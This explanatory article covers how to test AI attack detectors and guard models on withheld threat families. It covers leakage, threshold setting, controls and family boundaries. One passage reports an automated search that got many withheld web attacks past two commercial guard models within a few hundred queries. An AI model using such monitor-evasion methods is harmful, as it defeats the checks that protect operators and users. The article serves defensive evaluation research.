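# Holding out a whole threat family to test how AI models handle unseen hazards

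## What is a held-out family test, and what is it meant to show?

A held-out family test measures how an AI system handles a kind of danger that was left out of its training. The tester picks one threat family, a class of attacks or hazards that share a topic, technique, source or biological descent, and removes every example of it from the training material. The system trains on the rest, and the tester scores it on the removed examples. Developers want these tests because deployed systems meet dangers that did not exist, or that nobody had recorded, when their training ended. Nobody can collect examples of those dangers in advance, so the tester withholds a known one and treats it as new. The central question about these tests is how far that substitute can be trusted.

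In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) ran this kind of test on seven families of web attack, including SQL injection (database commands entered in a form field), cross-site scripting (hostile code planted in a web page) and path traversal (a file path written to reach outside the folder a site means to expose). They trained ModernBERT, a small language model with 149 million parameters, on ordinary web requests and six of the seven families, then tested it on the seventh. The model acts as a first filter, closing most requests on its own and escalating suspicious ones to a slower, more expensive reviewer, who can examine at most about 5% of the harmless traffic. ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of the path traversal attacks when that family was included in training, but only 55.4% of the same requests when it was left out. The rest would have been closed without review.

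A random split would not have revealed this. In a random split, the tester shuffles all the examples and sets some aside for testing, so every family appears in both training and test, and the test items resemble the training items. The resemblance is even closer in attack collections, because many entries are re-encodings of a few payloads (the payload is the part of a request that does the damage). Kisielewicz and colleagues point out that in their own data, variants of one payload can appear in both training and test and inflate the scores on families the detector knows. Some of the drop from 99.8% to 55.4% may therefore come from an inflated starting score.

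### Terms and measures

A detector is a model that sorts inputs into harmful and benign. A guard model is a detector that screens a language model's prompts or answers. Each decision by a detector falls into one of four cells. The table below applies ModernBERT's rates on withheld path traversal to round numbers of requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 554 caught | 446 missed |
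| 10,000 benign requests | 500 false alarms | 9,500 correctly passed |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector catches, here 554 in 1,000. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags, here 500 in 10,000. Neither means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. The false-positive rate also matters more than it seems to, because attacks are rare. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a detector with these rates on a site with ten million requests a day would catch about 5,500 attacks and raise nearly 500,000 false alarms.

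Both rates depend on the threshold above which the detector raises a flag. AUROC does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random benign one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. ModernBERT's AUROC on withheld path traversal averaged 0.889, which is fairly high, yet the detector missed almost half of the attacks. This can happen because a detector can rank most attacks above most benign requests and still score many attacks below the threshold its operator has to use.

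Testers usually withhold each family in turn and refit the system each time. This series is a leave-one-family-out test, and each run in it is a fold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious prompts, gives the procedure formally for whole datasets, and the same notation works for families. Let $F_1, \dots, F_K$ be the families, $f_{-i}$ the system fitted on everything except $F_i$, and $M$ the chosen measure, such as recall. The held-out score for family $i$ is then

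$$H_i = M(f_{-i}, F_i)$$

and the held-out gap is

$$G_i = M(f_{+i}, F_i) - M(f_{-i}, F_i)$$

where $f_{+i}$ is a system that did have the family in training. Both terms use the same test items, because otherwise a family that is simply hard to detect would look like a failure to generalise. For path traversal the gap is 44.4 points. (A related metric, in OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), sets a model's accuracy under an unfamiliar attack against that of a model trained on the attack.)

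A single result per family can mislead. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times without path traversal examples. The runs differed only in the random seed or small hardware irregularities, yet the share of traversal attacks the model escalated ranged from 50% to 81%. In every run, it escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from known families, meaning those kept in the training data. An operator who looked only at known families could not have told which runs were better at catching traversal attacks.

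The gap is also uninformative for some systems. Modern language models first go through pretraining, a broad round of training on a very large body of data. An operator can then use one without showing it any examples of the task, which is called zero-shot use. Two commercial models in the same comparison, TypeSafe's Jev and Cloudflare's Clef, were used this way. Each read a request and returned a probability that it was an attack. Both escalated at least 97.6% of every family within the 5% budget. But neither was trained locally on attacks, so there was no family to withhold. Their decisions at that budget were therefore the same in every fold, and their gap was zero by construction. The payloads are public and neither company fully documents its training data, so both models may already have been trained on examples of all seven families.

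A worse possible cause of a high score is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the test data without being what makes an item harmful. In the public benchmark that supplied the seven families, every attack used the same request template, so a classifier could separate attacks from ordinary traffic perfectly (AUROC 1.000) without reading the payloads. Kisielewicz and colleagues removed that clue by moving the payloads into real browsing requests. They also built benign twins, copies of harmful requests in which only the harmful part is replaced with a legitimate value. A detector that flags both a harmful request and its twin is reacting to the parts they share.

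### Three objects of testing

The tests described so far evaluate detectors, and good performance is easy to define for a detector. It means high recall at a false-positive rate that users can tolerate.

With a language model, the test should measure how it answers when someone asks about a hazard that its safety training did not cover. Graders have to judge the whole answer. OpenAI's researchers did this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They scored answers in each harm category for safety, from 0 to 1, and then scored the safe answers for helpfulness, from 1 to 4. Without the helpfulness score, a model that refused every request would get the highest score.

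Testers sometimes confuse guard models with the language models they protect. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 systems for screening language models, criticizes the common practice of measuring a guard model's accuracy on well-known collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. These collections were made to test language models. Many of the prompts came from a search against one particular language model, so the guard model's score partly reflects that language model's weaknesses. The two also need different standards of success, because a guard model should flag a jailbreak attempt whether or not it would have worked, while a language model fails only if it complies.

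A tester can also measure what a model knows, or can do, in the withheld area. Suppose a developer removes a body of hazardous biology from the pretraining data so that the finished model cannot help anyone misuse it. The developer hopes for a low score, because a high one means that the model learned the material elsewhere or pieced it together from related subjects. But the removal may also leave the model less able to recognise that a request is dangerous. Readers therefore need to know which of these abilities the tester measured before they can tell whether a poor result on a withheld family is good or bad.

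### Where the method comes from

Network security faced this problem early because of zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before anyone has disclosed them. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues) describes an evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The laboratory simulated the traffic of a small Air Force base and gave six research groups seven weeks of labelled data to tune their systems. It then tested the systems on two weeks of unlabelled data, which included some attacks that were absent from the first seven weeks. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of the old attacks. They missed roughly half of the new ones in two important classes, break-ins from outside and attacks that knock a service offline. For some of the new attacks, the organisers had looked for weaknesses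 that nobody had yet exploited, which later held-out tests rarely do.

A data-mining contest reused the material the next year, with 24 attack types in the training data and 14 more that appeared only in the test data. According to the contest's description, the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, some experts believed that most novel attacks were variants of known ones, so the signatures of known attacks would be enough to catch them. The 1998 results cast doubt on that belief. Researchers later began withholding attack classes one at a time. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) used this method to simulate zero-day attacks.

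Machine learning researchers arrived at the same design while trying to build models that keep working on data unlike their training data, a goal they call domain generalisation. They settled on a leave-one-domain-out rule, which the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) describes as training on some domains and then testing directly on another, with no adaptation in between. Results were still hard to compare. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets under uniform conditions and found that plain training on the pooled data, done carefully, performed as well as the specialised methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how they choose its settings. This applies to threat families as well, because a family is no longer held out if the tester uses results on it to pick settings.

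Researchers working on safeguards for language models took up the idea in 2024. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), in *BELLS*, proposed a benchmark with a section of "emerging failure tests", small tests on recent or unfamiliar kinds of failure, as a stand-in for problems that a safeguard's developers did not know existed. They suggested keeping some of these tests private so that developers could not train on them. In a talk that summer, Dorn and Variengien (2024), in *BELLS Future-Proofing Agent Supervision*, argued that safeguards become less effective over time by default because the ways systems fail keep changing. They called this loss a "generalization gap". The *BELLS* paper left the emerging failure tests for later and delivered a dataset of AI agents playing text adventures. Its 2026 successor, BELLS-O, compares safeguards on detection rate, false-positive rate, speed and cost,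 which buyers need to know, but not on the generalization gap.

### Four claims a result might support

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the same held-out score. In rising order, they may conclude that:

1. the system copes with this family;
2. it copes with other known families that its training lacked;
3. it copes with hazards that arise later;
4. it copes with adversaries who adapt to it.

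A held-out family test most directly supports claims about the family tested, and even those require several training runs and enough test items. ModernBERT caught every withheld example of Shellshock, a 2014 flaw in a widely used command interpreter, but with so few examples, its true detection rate could be much lower.

To generalise from one family to others, we have to treat the families as a sample. ModernBERT's recall averages about 90% across the seven families, each withheld in turn, but falls to 56% for path traversal. The survey of domain generalisation notes that some researchers report the average over withheld domains and others the worst case. Here, the detector looks dependable by the average but not by the worst case. Recall on an eighth family could be lower than either figure. A statistical guarantee would require the families to be exchangeable, meaning that their order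 carries no information, so that those already seen are a fair guide to the next. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried a rule with such a guarantee: on average, it should close no more than 5% of attacks exchangeable with those used to set it. With ModernBERT, it closed 1.2% of attacks from known families and 65% of withheld path traversal attacks.

Hazards that appear after a model's release also test how it performs over time, but there is little evidence on them. Jev escalated all nine of the web exploits in the study that became public after its release, which is encouraging, but with only nine cases the true escalation rate could be as low as 66%. All nine also belonged to known classes of attack, so a detector could catch them all and still miss a kind of attack that nobody has described.

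A held-out family test does not show how a detector handles attackers who adapt, because the test items stay the same however the detector responds. An automated search by Kisielewicz and colleagues, which used Jev's probabilities as feedback, got 43% of 99 withheld attacks past the model within 300 queries each. Jev's answers vary from one call to the next, and when the researchers resubmitted the successful requests, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers. A shorter search got 26% of 72 attacks past Clef. Clef answers identically every time, so each of those requests got past it again.

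## Where does one threat family end and the next begin?

No official list of threat families exists, so testers have to draw the boundaries themselves. The seven families in the web-attack test are one way of dividing up attacks. A tester who divided them differently would have withheld different requests and got different scores, so readers can't interpret a held-out score well without knowing where the boundaries lie.

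### Five ways to draw a family

Testers group dangerous items by harm topic, attack technique, source dataset, biological descent or date of appearance.

A threat family can be defined by topic or by technique, and one prompt can belong to a family of each kind. *GLiGuard* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to label unsafe prompts by both harm category and jailbreak strategy, then trained a small guard model on them. A role-play prompt that asks for help with fraud would belong to a fraud family and a role-play family. If the tester withholds fraud, the detector still trains on role-play prompts about other topics, and if the tester withholds role-play, it still trains on plain requests for help with fraud. Withholding only the combination makes an easier test than either, because the detector still trains on fraud and role-play separately.

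Treating each source dataset as a family requires no labeling, but two datasets can be near copies. *When Benchmarks Lie* counts its 18 datasets as 17 families because two of them, Gandalf and Mosscap, used identical system prompts (the standing instructions given to a language model). For models of genes and proteins, biological descent is a good way to define families, because species, genera and larger groups already form a tree.

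Dividing threats by date most closely matches developers' concern about future hazards, but a recent attack can be of an old kind. Kisielewicz and colleagues collected exploits for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. Only 114 of these vulnerabilities, such as file uploads and authentication bypasses, had no counterpart among the seven older families.

Log4Shell, one of those seven families, is a useful example because many people have classified it. It is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, that let an attacker who controlled the text of a log message run code on the server. The table lists its category under four of the schemes, but descent does not apply to it.

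| Scheme | Family that contains Log4Shell | Related material that stays in training |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, as in the seven-family test | Log4Shell alone | Command-execution attacks, which also run an attacker's code on the server |
| Source dataset | The public payload collection behind all seven families | Log4Shell attacks in other collections |
| Date | Flaws published from December 2021 onwards | Older attacks of similar kinds |
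| Harm topic, if a user asks a chatbot for help with it | Hacking | Requests about fraud or data theft that involve a break-in |

Experts classify Log4Shell differently even when they use the same scheme. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as input validation. Recorded Future's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), a security company's entry for the same flaw, lists three other types: uncontrolled resource consumption, unsafe handling of stored objects, and injection into an expression language. A tester who withheld "input validation" flaws would remove Log4Shell using INCIBE's labels but keep it using Recorded Future's.

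Dates are a firmer boundary, but they can split a threat family. The first fix for Log4Shell was incomplete in some configurations, and the remaining flaw got its own entry in the US vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2021-45046*. A cutoff between the two entries would put the original flaw in the training data and its closest relative in the test.

### How wide to draw it

Families also nest. A single Log4Shell payload belongs to a group of re-encodings of the same text, and that group is part of Log4Shell. Log4Shell is one of the attacks that hide instructions in input, which are in turn a kind of web attack. A tester can withhold data at any of these levels.

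If the held-out family is too narrow, its close relatives stay in the training data, as they do in a random split, and the test is too easy for the developer to learn much about new hazards. In biology, for example, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that learning carried over readily between viral species of the same genus but much less between genera.

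If the held-out family is too broad, the remaining training data may not teach the general idea of harm. A detector that never trained on any web attack has no examples from which to learn what an attack is, so a low score reflects that gap rather than the difficulty of the particular hazard. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, report something like this extreme. Before any safety training, the language model behind their guard model flagged none of the harmful items in their validation set. It also hadn't been trained to do the sorting task, so missing knowledge of harm may not be the only reason for the zero. The same ambiguity would affect any test that withheld nearly everything harmful.

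The right width depends on the claim the developer wants to make. Withholding a narrow group is enough to test for next month's variants of a known attack, but testing for a new class of attack requires withholding a whole class while leaving several unrelated classes in training, so that the detector still learns what attacks have in common. Where the budget allows, it is better to withhold at several widths and report how the score changes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) does this for models trained on protein sequences, using nested tiers that widen from influenza A to all viruses and then to close non-viral relatives as well. A steep drop in the score between two tiers shows the width at which the relatives left in training no longer help the model.

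### Items with several labels

Many harmful items belong to more than one family at the same level. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 34,248 prompts and exchanges for training guard models, with 12 core harm categories and 9 finer ones. Its sample entry, a question about sending a bomb to a friend, is labelled both "Guns/Illegal Weapons" and "Criminal Planning/Confessions". At least three annotators labelled each item. To chart the collection, the researchers treated the category most annotators had chosen as the item's primary one and broke ties at random.

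That is harmless in a chart, but it would spoil a held-out test. Suppose a tester withholds weapons and removes every item whose primary category is weapons. If the bomb question happened to land under criminal planning, it stays in training, and the detector learns about bombs from it. Write $L(x)$ for all the labels that any annotator gave item $x$, $m(x)$ for its primary label and $h$ for the held-out category. Removal by primary label leaves behind

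$$\{x : h \in L(x),\ m(x) \neq h\}$$

The remedy is to remove every item with $h \in L(x)$, even if only one annotator chose that label. This still misses some items, because Ghosh and colleagues told their annotators to pick the smallest set of categories that fitted. A text about weapons may have no weapons label if another category seemed sufficient. Agreement between annotators was about 74%. Searching the remaining items by keyword or with a language model, then reading the hits, should catch some of what the labels miss.

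In the test set, the tester should score items whose only label is $h$ separately from mixed ones. A detector can flag the bomb question because it resembles other criminal plans, even if the detector has learned nothing about weapons. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, a study of whether different harms depend on the same parts of a model. When they worked with malware and then tested on privacy violations, they excluded prompts that spanned both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. This gives a clean comparison but leaves out a kind of request that real users make, so testers should score mixed items separately rather than drop them.

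Removing every item with the label also takes examples away from other families. If the detector's recall on those families drops in the same run, part of the held-out gap may come from the smaller training set.

Pooling several collections makes this harder, because their categories rarely match. Ghosh and colleagues map OpenAI's single category "Violence" to three of their own: violence, criminal planning, and guns and illegal weapons. A tester who withholds weapons from a pool of both collections has to check all of OpenAI's violence items too. Security data have the same problem. Kisielewicz and colleagues sorted exploits with several tags by whichever tag came first in a fixed order, and they call the resulting classes approximate.

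### Measuring the distance to the training set

A label puts an item on one side of a boundary, but it does not tell the tester how far the item is from the nearest thing on the other side. A distance measure can. For a held-out family $F_i$ and the harmful items $T$ that remain in training, one useful summary is

$$D(F_i) = \operatorname{median}_{x \in F_i}\ \min_{z \in T}\ d(x, z)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two items. For each test item the formula finds its nearest relative in training, then takes the middle value across the family. The nearest relative matters more than the average one, because a single close match can be enough for a detector to recognise an item. The difficulty lies in choosing $d$.

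**Shared wording** is the easiest criterion to apply. Kisielewicz and colleagues reduced each payload to a skeleton by decoding it, putting it in lower case and replacing every run of punctuation with a space. Payloads with the same skeleton are variants of one text. This method misses paraphrases and translations, which can express the same threat in different words. Shared wording can also make unrelated items look similar. In their study, much of what the families had in common was the way the benchmark had encoded them. One detector that used only short runs of characters escalated between 36% and 94% of each held-out family other than path traversal. When the researchers decoded all the requests and retrained it, the range fell to between 8% and 61%.

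**Embedding distance** is meant to measure how much two texts differ in meaning, regardless of wording. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This catches many paraphrases, but embeddings tend to reflect subject more than purpose, so a question about treating a poisoning may sit near a question about causing one. The distances also depend on the embedding model, which may place two attacks far apart that the detector under test treats alike.

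**Shared mechanism** is the test of whether two hazards work in the same way. Log4Shell and ordinary command execution look different as text, but both end with a server running an attacker's code. People have to judge this, and the conflicting entries for Log4Shell show that competent people disagree. A shared mechanism helps a detector only if the detector recognizes it, and one that reads surface text may not.

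Researchers can look inside a language model for mechanisms that threat families share. Orgad and colleagues found the parameters that mattered most for harmful answers in one category and set them to zero, which made harmful answers rarer in other categories too. For example, parameters found with malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while a set found with trivia questions barely overlapped with the harmful ones. So two topics with no vocabulary in common can depend on many of the same parameters, and withholding one of them may remove less than it seems to. This finding is about producing harmful answers. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests, so a guard model, which only has to recognise harm, need not share parameters across topics in the same way. The pattern was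 also much clearer in models that had gone through safety training.

**Sequence similarity** serves the same purpose for genes and proteins. Software lines up two sequences and measures how well they match. Maiwald and colleagues used such a check to remove test proteins that were near-duplicates of training proteins. However, two proteins can keep the same shape and function long after their sequences have drifted apart, so they will score as distant. Two proteins can also score as close even though a few changes have altered what one of them does.

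These measures fail in different cases, so a tester learns more by using two. Test items whose wording is far from the training data but whose embeddings are close to it are likely paraphrases, and are worth reading before anyone counts them as new.

### New names for old hazards

Some developers test on categories that differ from the training categories only in name. Shieldstral, the guard model by Calvi and colleagues, takes a text or image and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. Operators can write their own questions, so the developers wanted to know how well the model handles rules it was not trained on. They generated training data from a taxonomy of 11 broad classes and 73 narrow categories, drawn from existing datasets. They designed a separate test taxonomy from scratch, with 12 broad classes and 52 narrow categories, and used different language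 models to write the test items.

The training and test categories differ in names, detail and grouping. "Indiscriminate Weapons" in training becomes "WMDs" in the test. Fifteen hate-related categories become four, and one large class of crime becomes three. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% on the test (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct). Calvi and colleagues argue that Shieldstral could not have reached this score by memorising training labels, and that seems right. The result matters to an operator who wants to phrase a policy in new words.

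But the test doesn't hold out any broad class of hazard. The researchers count loose counterparts in training for 10 of the 12 test classes, and their own alignment of the two taxonomies places the other two, cybercrime and drug crimes, under the training class for criminal activity. A held-out test needs a class that appears only in the test taxonomy, but the only broad class without a counterpart, which covers jailbreaks and similar attacks, is in the training taxonomy.

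An early version of the model trained only on public safety data had a recall of 46% and an F1 of 61.1% on a validation set built from the test taxonomy. Adding the generated data raised recall to 95% and F1 to 84.4%. Calvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model adapts to unseen policies. However, the generated data covered much the same hazards under other names, and the same language models wrote both the generated data and the validation set. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the model learned to apply new rules or saw more examples of the same hazards in a familiar style.

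Ghosh and colleagues ran a smaller test with a similar weakness. They tried their guard model on categories they described as new, including financial, legal and medical advice, but their taxonomy already had a category called "Unauthorized Advice".

Renaming a hazard is a weaker test than removing it from the training data, because the detector only has to match a new description to content it was trained on. Shieldstral's F1 on "WMDs" was 93.6%. To find out how much of that depends on having seen such content in training, its developers would have to remove everything about these weapons from both the public and the generated data, whatever its label, then retrain the model and test it with the same question on the same items.

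## How is a family removed from everything the system is fitted on?

Deleting a family from the training file is only part of removing it. A detector's behaviour also depends on when its training stopped, which of several trained versions the developer kept, how raw scores become probabilities and where the threshold sits. For a language model it depends on the prompt as well. Developers use data to make all of these choices, so the family has to be absent from that data too. The full procedure is:

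1. **Fix the families.** Before training anything, write down their boundaries, the rule for items with several labels, the false-positive rate and the number of training runs.
2. **Remove one family from everything used for fitting.** This covers the training data, the validation data (used to pick settings and decide when to stop), the calibration data (used to turn scores into probabilities), the data that set the threshold, the examples in any prompt, and the comparison that decides which model to use.
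3. **Remove near-duplicates** of the family from what remains, whatever their labels.
4. **Refit** the system from its original starting point with several random seeds.
5. **Test** each refitted system on the withheld family and on fresh benign items.
6. **Repeat** for every family, returning the previous one to the data each time.

The web-attack study by Kisielewicz and colleagues follows most of this. They first set aside 5% of the data for development, then divided the rest 60/20/20 into training, calibration and test. They assigned each item using a hash (a fixed function of its text), so identical payloads always went to the same part. In each fold, the withheld family appeared only in the test part.

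These steps cannot undo what a pretrained model learned before the tester received it, which is a separate problem.

### Where the family can leak back in

Most leaks raise the held-out score, but not all of them do.

| Where the family leaks in | What happens to the held-out score |
|---|---|
| Harmful training examples | It rises towards the score for known families |
| Benign training examples that contain unnoticed attacks | It falls, because the detector learns to pass them |
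| Weights carried over from an earlier fold | It rises, because those weights already reflect the family |
| Validation data | It rises, because the developer keeps the settings that suit the family |
| Calibration data | Recall may stay the same while the probabilities look more reliable |
| Data that set the threshold | It usually rises, along with false alarms |
| Prompt wording or examples | It usually rises, because the prompt describes the hazard |
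| Choice of model | It rises, because the winner is partly the luckiest candidate |

The withheld family can also leak in through the calibration data, which is easy to overlook. Kisielewicz and colleagues used a calibration step that keeps requests in the same order, so it could not change which ones fell within the 5% budget, but it did change the probabilities an analyst would read. ModernBERT gave 56% of the withheld path traversal attacks a probability below 0.05 of being attacks. If the calibration data had included path traversal, the calibration step could have learned that middling scores often belong to attacks. Many of those confident errors would probably have disappeared from the results, even though the detector would have been no better at ranking the attacks.

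A threshold can leak information about the withheld family, depending on how the tester sets it. If the tester picks the threshold that catches 95% of the attacks in the calibration data, and those attacks include the withheld family, the family's low scores pull the threshold down. The detector then catches more of the family but also raises more false alarms. Setting the threshold on benign items alone avoids this.

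A prompt can give away the held-out family through its wording as well as its examples. Kisielewicz and colleagues asked the zero-shot models whether a request was trying to attack, exploit, probe or abuse the application, which names no family. They wrote the question before any run and checked it on the development data, which could include attacks from any family. Because they did not change the wording after the check, little information about the held-out family could leak into the prompt. If they had rewritten the question after noticing missed path traversal attacks, they would have been fitting the prompt to the family they meant to withhold.

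Near-duplicates can shrink or widen the gap between the known and held-out scores. If copies of the withheld attacks remain in training under another family's label, the held-out score rises and the gap shrinks. In the web-attack study, the hash treats two encodings of one payload as different texts, so re-encoded payloads can inflate the known score and widen the gap. Keeping all variants of an attack in the same part of the data would fix both problems.

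### Why settings must not be chosen on the held-out family

A developer who never trains on the withheld family can still fit the system to it by using scores on that family to choose among finished models. For example, ModernBERT was trained ten times without path traversal attacks. A developer who kept the run with the highest recall on those attacks would report 81%, although the three main runs averaged 56%.

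Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain why this matters in domain generalisation. They treat the choice of settings as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model itself, so data used to choose settings are in effect training data. They compare three ways of choosing:

- **Pooled validation** sets aside part of every training domain, combines those parts and picks the settings that score best on them. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
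- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** withholds each training domain in turn, averages the scores on the withheld domains and picks the settings with the best average. It assumes that training and test domains come from a common pool of domains.
- **Oracle selection** picks the settings that score best on data from the test domain.

They reject oracle selection as a benchmarking method because it requires access to the domain that is supposed to be unseen. When they report it for comparison, they limit each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain and do not allow early stopping. They ask other researchers to label such results clearly and state a similar limit.

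Their results on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours are misleading clues to the label, show how much the choice can matter. With pooled validation, all nine training methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. With oracle selection, the method invariant risk minimization reached 70.2%, almost seven points ahead of the next best. The oracle results alone would suggest that one method had solved much of the problem, but nobody could have found those settings without the test data. Across all seven datasets, the average benefit of oracle selection was much smaller, about two points.

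*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses this difference, the oracle score minus the score under ordinary selection, as a measure of possible leakage. Testing on several unseen domains at once reduced the difference, since settings that happen to suit one domain are less likely to suit them all. Someone testing threat families could likewise withhold two or three at once, though that leaves less to train on.

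*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) still uses oracle selection, and *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends it as the more realistic choice, because practitioners rarely deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from its new setting. This is reasonable for a hospital that can label a few of its own scans before using a model, but it doesn't apply to a hazard that nobody has encountered, because there is no data to check the model on.

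The evidence is mixed on which of the two legitimate methods is better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that plain training averaged 67.0% with pooled validation and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation, though most of that difference came from Colored MNIST. By contrast, on *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real shifts such as new hospitals and new countries, choosing settings on a separate set of unfamiliar domains did as well as ordinary validation or slightly better.

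A more recent experiment in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) compared two methods of choosing among the same 64 candidate settings, and neither was clearly better. One method chose by pooled validation. The other kept the 16 best candidates by pooled validation, then picked the one whose scores on withheld training domains were high and steady. Across 14 test domains, the second method scored 0.1 percentage points higher on average, with an interval from −0.7 to +1.0, but it scored lower on nine of the 14.

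The tester may therefore choose between the validation methods by the number of training runs each needs. With seven threat families and 20 candidate settings, pooled validation takes 7 × 20 = 140 runs. Withholding each of the six remaining families in turn, within every fold, takes 7 × 6 × 20 = 840. Pooled validation is a reasonable default, provided the tester commits to it in advance.

That commitment matters because the selection rule can itself be fitted to the test. Zaveri distinguishes between using a rule to choose settings and designing the rule. He designed his on two datasets whose test results he had already seen, then froze it before training or testing on two others. A team working on threat families can do the same by not looking at one or two families until the detector, settings and selection rule are final. Each look at a family makes it a weaker test of how the detector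 handles unseen threats. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the benchmarking of domain generalisation contradictory because researchers consult the same "unseen" domain many times during a project.

### How many times to refit

Three runs that differ only in the random seed are a common minimum, but some systems need more. *WILDS* normally averages three runs, but uses ten for a dataset of tumour images from different hospitals because results on it varied so much between runs. Changing only the seed also doesn't show how much the results depend on which settings the search happened to try. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new settings, new starting weights and new data splits, which took 45,900 trained networks. Few safety teams have the resources to do that, but they can at least report the range across runs beside the average and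 avoid choosing a favourite run after the test.

### The held-out gap needs a control

A low held-out score may only mean that the family is hard, so the tester needs a control, a system built the same way with the family included. With $T_i$ for the part of family $i$ reserved for testing and $S$ for the number of seeds, the held-out gap averaged over seeds is

$$G_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[M\big(f_{+i}^{(s)}, T_i\big) - M\big(f_{-i}^{(s)}, T_i\big)\right]$$

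where the control $f_{+i}^{(s)}$ had the rest of family $i$ in training, but not $T_i$ itself.

A common shortcut is to compare the held-out score with the score on *other*, known families. This can overstate the loss from holding a family out, because that family may be harder to detect even with training. *WILDS* gives an example using models that find heads of wheat in photographs. Models trained on European fields scored 77.1 on new European images and about 50 on images from North America and Australia, a difference of some 27 points. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out. Moving some of the overseas images into training raised the score on the remaining ones from 49.6 to only 63.3. That gain of 13.7 points is about half of the original difference.

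In another case the gap almost disappears. *WILDS* describes models that predict whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The models' performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, and training on the groups they performed worst on did not reduce the differences. The researchers suspect that the records for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. If a threat family behaved like this, collecting more examples of it would help little, and the developer would need better labels or a detector with access to more information. A large gap, by contrast, means that examples of the family would help.

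The control should train on about as many items as the held-out system. Otherwise, part of the gap between their results may come from the difference in training data size. *WILDS* handles this by replacing some of the original training examples instead of adding to them.

A leave-one-family-out test can supply controls without extra runs. With seven families, six of the seven folds include path traversal in training, and Kisielewicz and colleagues took their 99.8% figure for known path traversal from those folds. Each of these folds leaves out another family, so the comparison is slightly imperfect, but it clearly shows that path traversal is not hard to detect in itself. The study's detector based on short runs of characters caught 97.3% of the same attacks when path traversal was in training and 2.1% when it was held out.

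### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company tests a detector for scam email on three families, at a false-positive rate of 5% throughout.

| Invented family | Recall when known | Recall when held out | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Fake password resets | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Fake job offers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

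The mean held-out recall is (0.95 + 0.50 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.79, and the worst case is 0.50. No family in the table has a recall near 0.79. A manager who used the mean to plan would expect 210 misses in a thousand emails from a new family, but the detector would miss 500 if that family resembled the password resets. A second detector with a recall of 0.79 on every family would have the same mean, and the estimate of 210 misses would be correct for each of those families.

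Pooling the emails can hide a weak family even more. Suppose the test contains 1,000 fake invoices, 1,000 fake job offers and only 100 fake password resets. The detector catches 950 + 920 + 50 = 1,920 of 2,100, a recall of 0.91. It misses half of the password resets, but this barely lowers the overall recall because the company had few examples of them, as is often the case for new threats.

The company also needs the control column to interpret the held-out score of 0.50. If recall on known password resets had been 0.52, the gap would be only 0.02. The company would then know that its detector is poor at password resets in general, and that withholding them had little effect on the score.

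### Why the false-positive rate must stay fixed

Any detector can catch more attacks if its threshold is lowered. Suppose the company lowered it in the password-reset fold, which raised false positives from 5% to 20% and recall from 0.50 to 0.85. The gap would shrink from 0.47 to 0.12 even though the detector had not improved.

Keeping the same numerical threshold does not solve this, because refitting changes the scores. A score of 0.5 may exceed the scores of 95% of benign items in one fold and 80% in another. Scores can also shift when the benign traffic changes. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged between 96% and 100% of each attack family in the web-attack study, but it also flagged 91.8% of the harmless requests in an older, synthetic dataset.

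The tester should instead set a new threshold for each system from its scores on benign calibration items. If $b$ is the false-positive rate that users can tolerate, the threshold for fold $i$ is

$$t_i = Q_{1-b}\big(\{s_{-i}(x) : x \in B\}\big)$$

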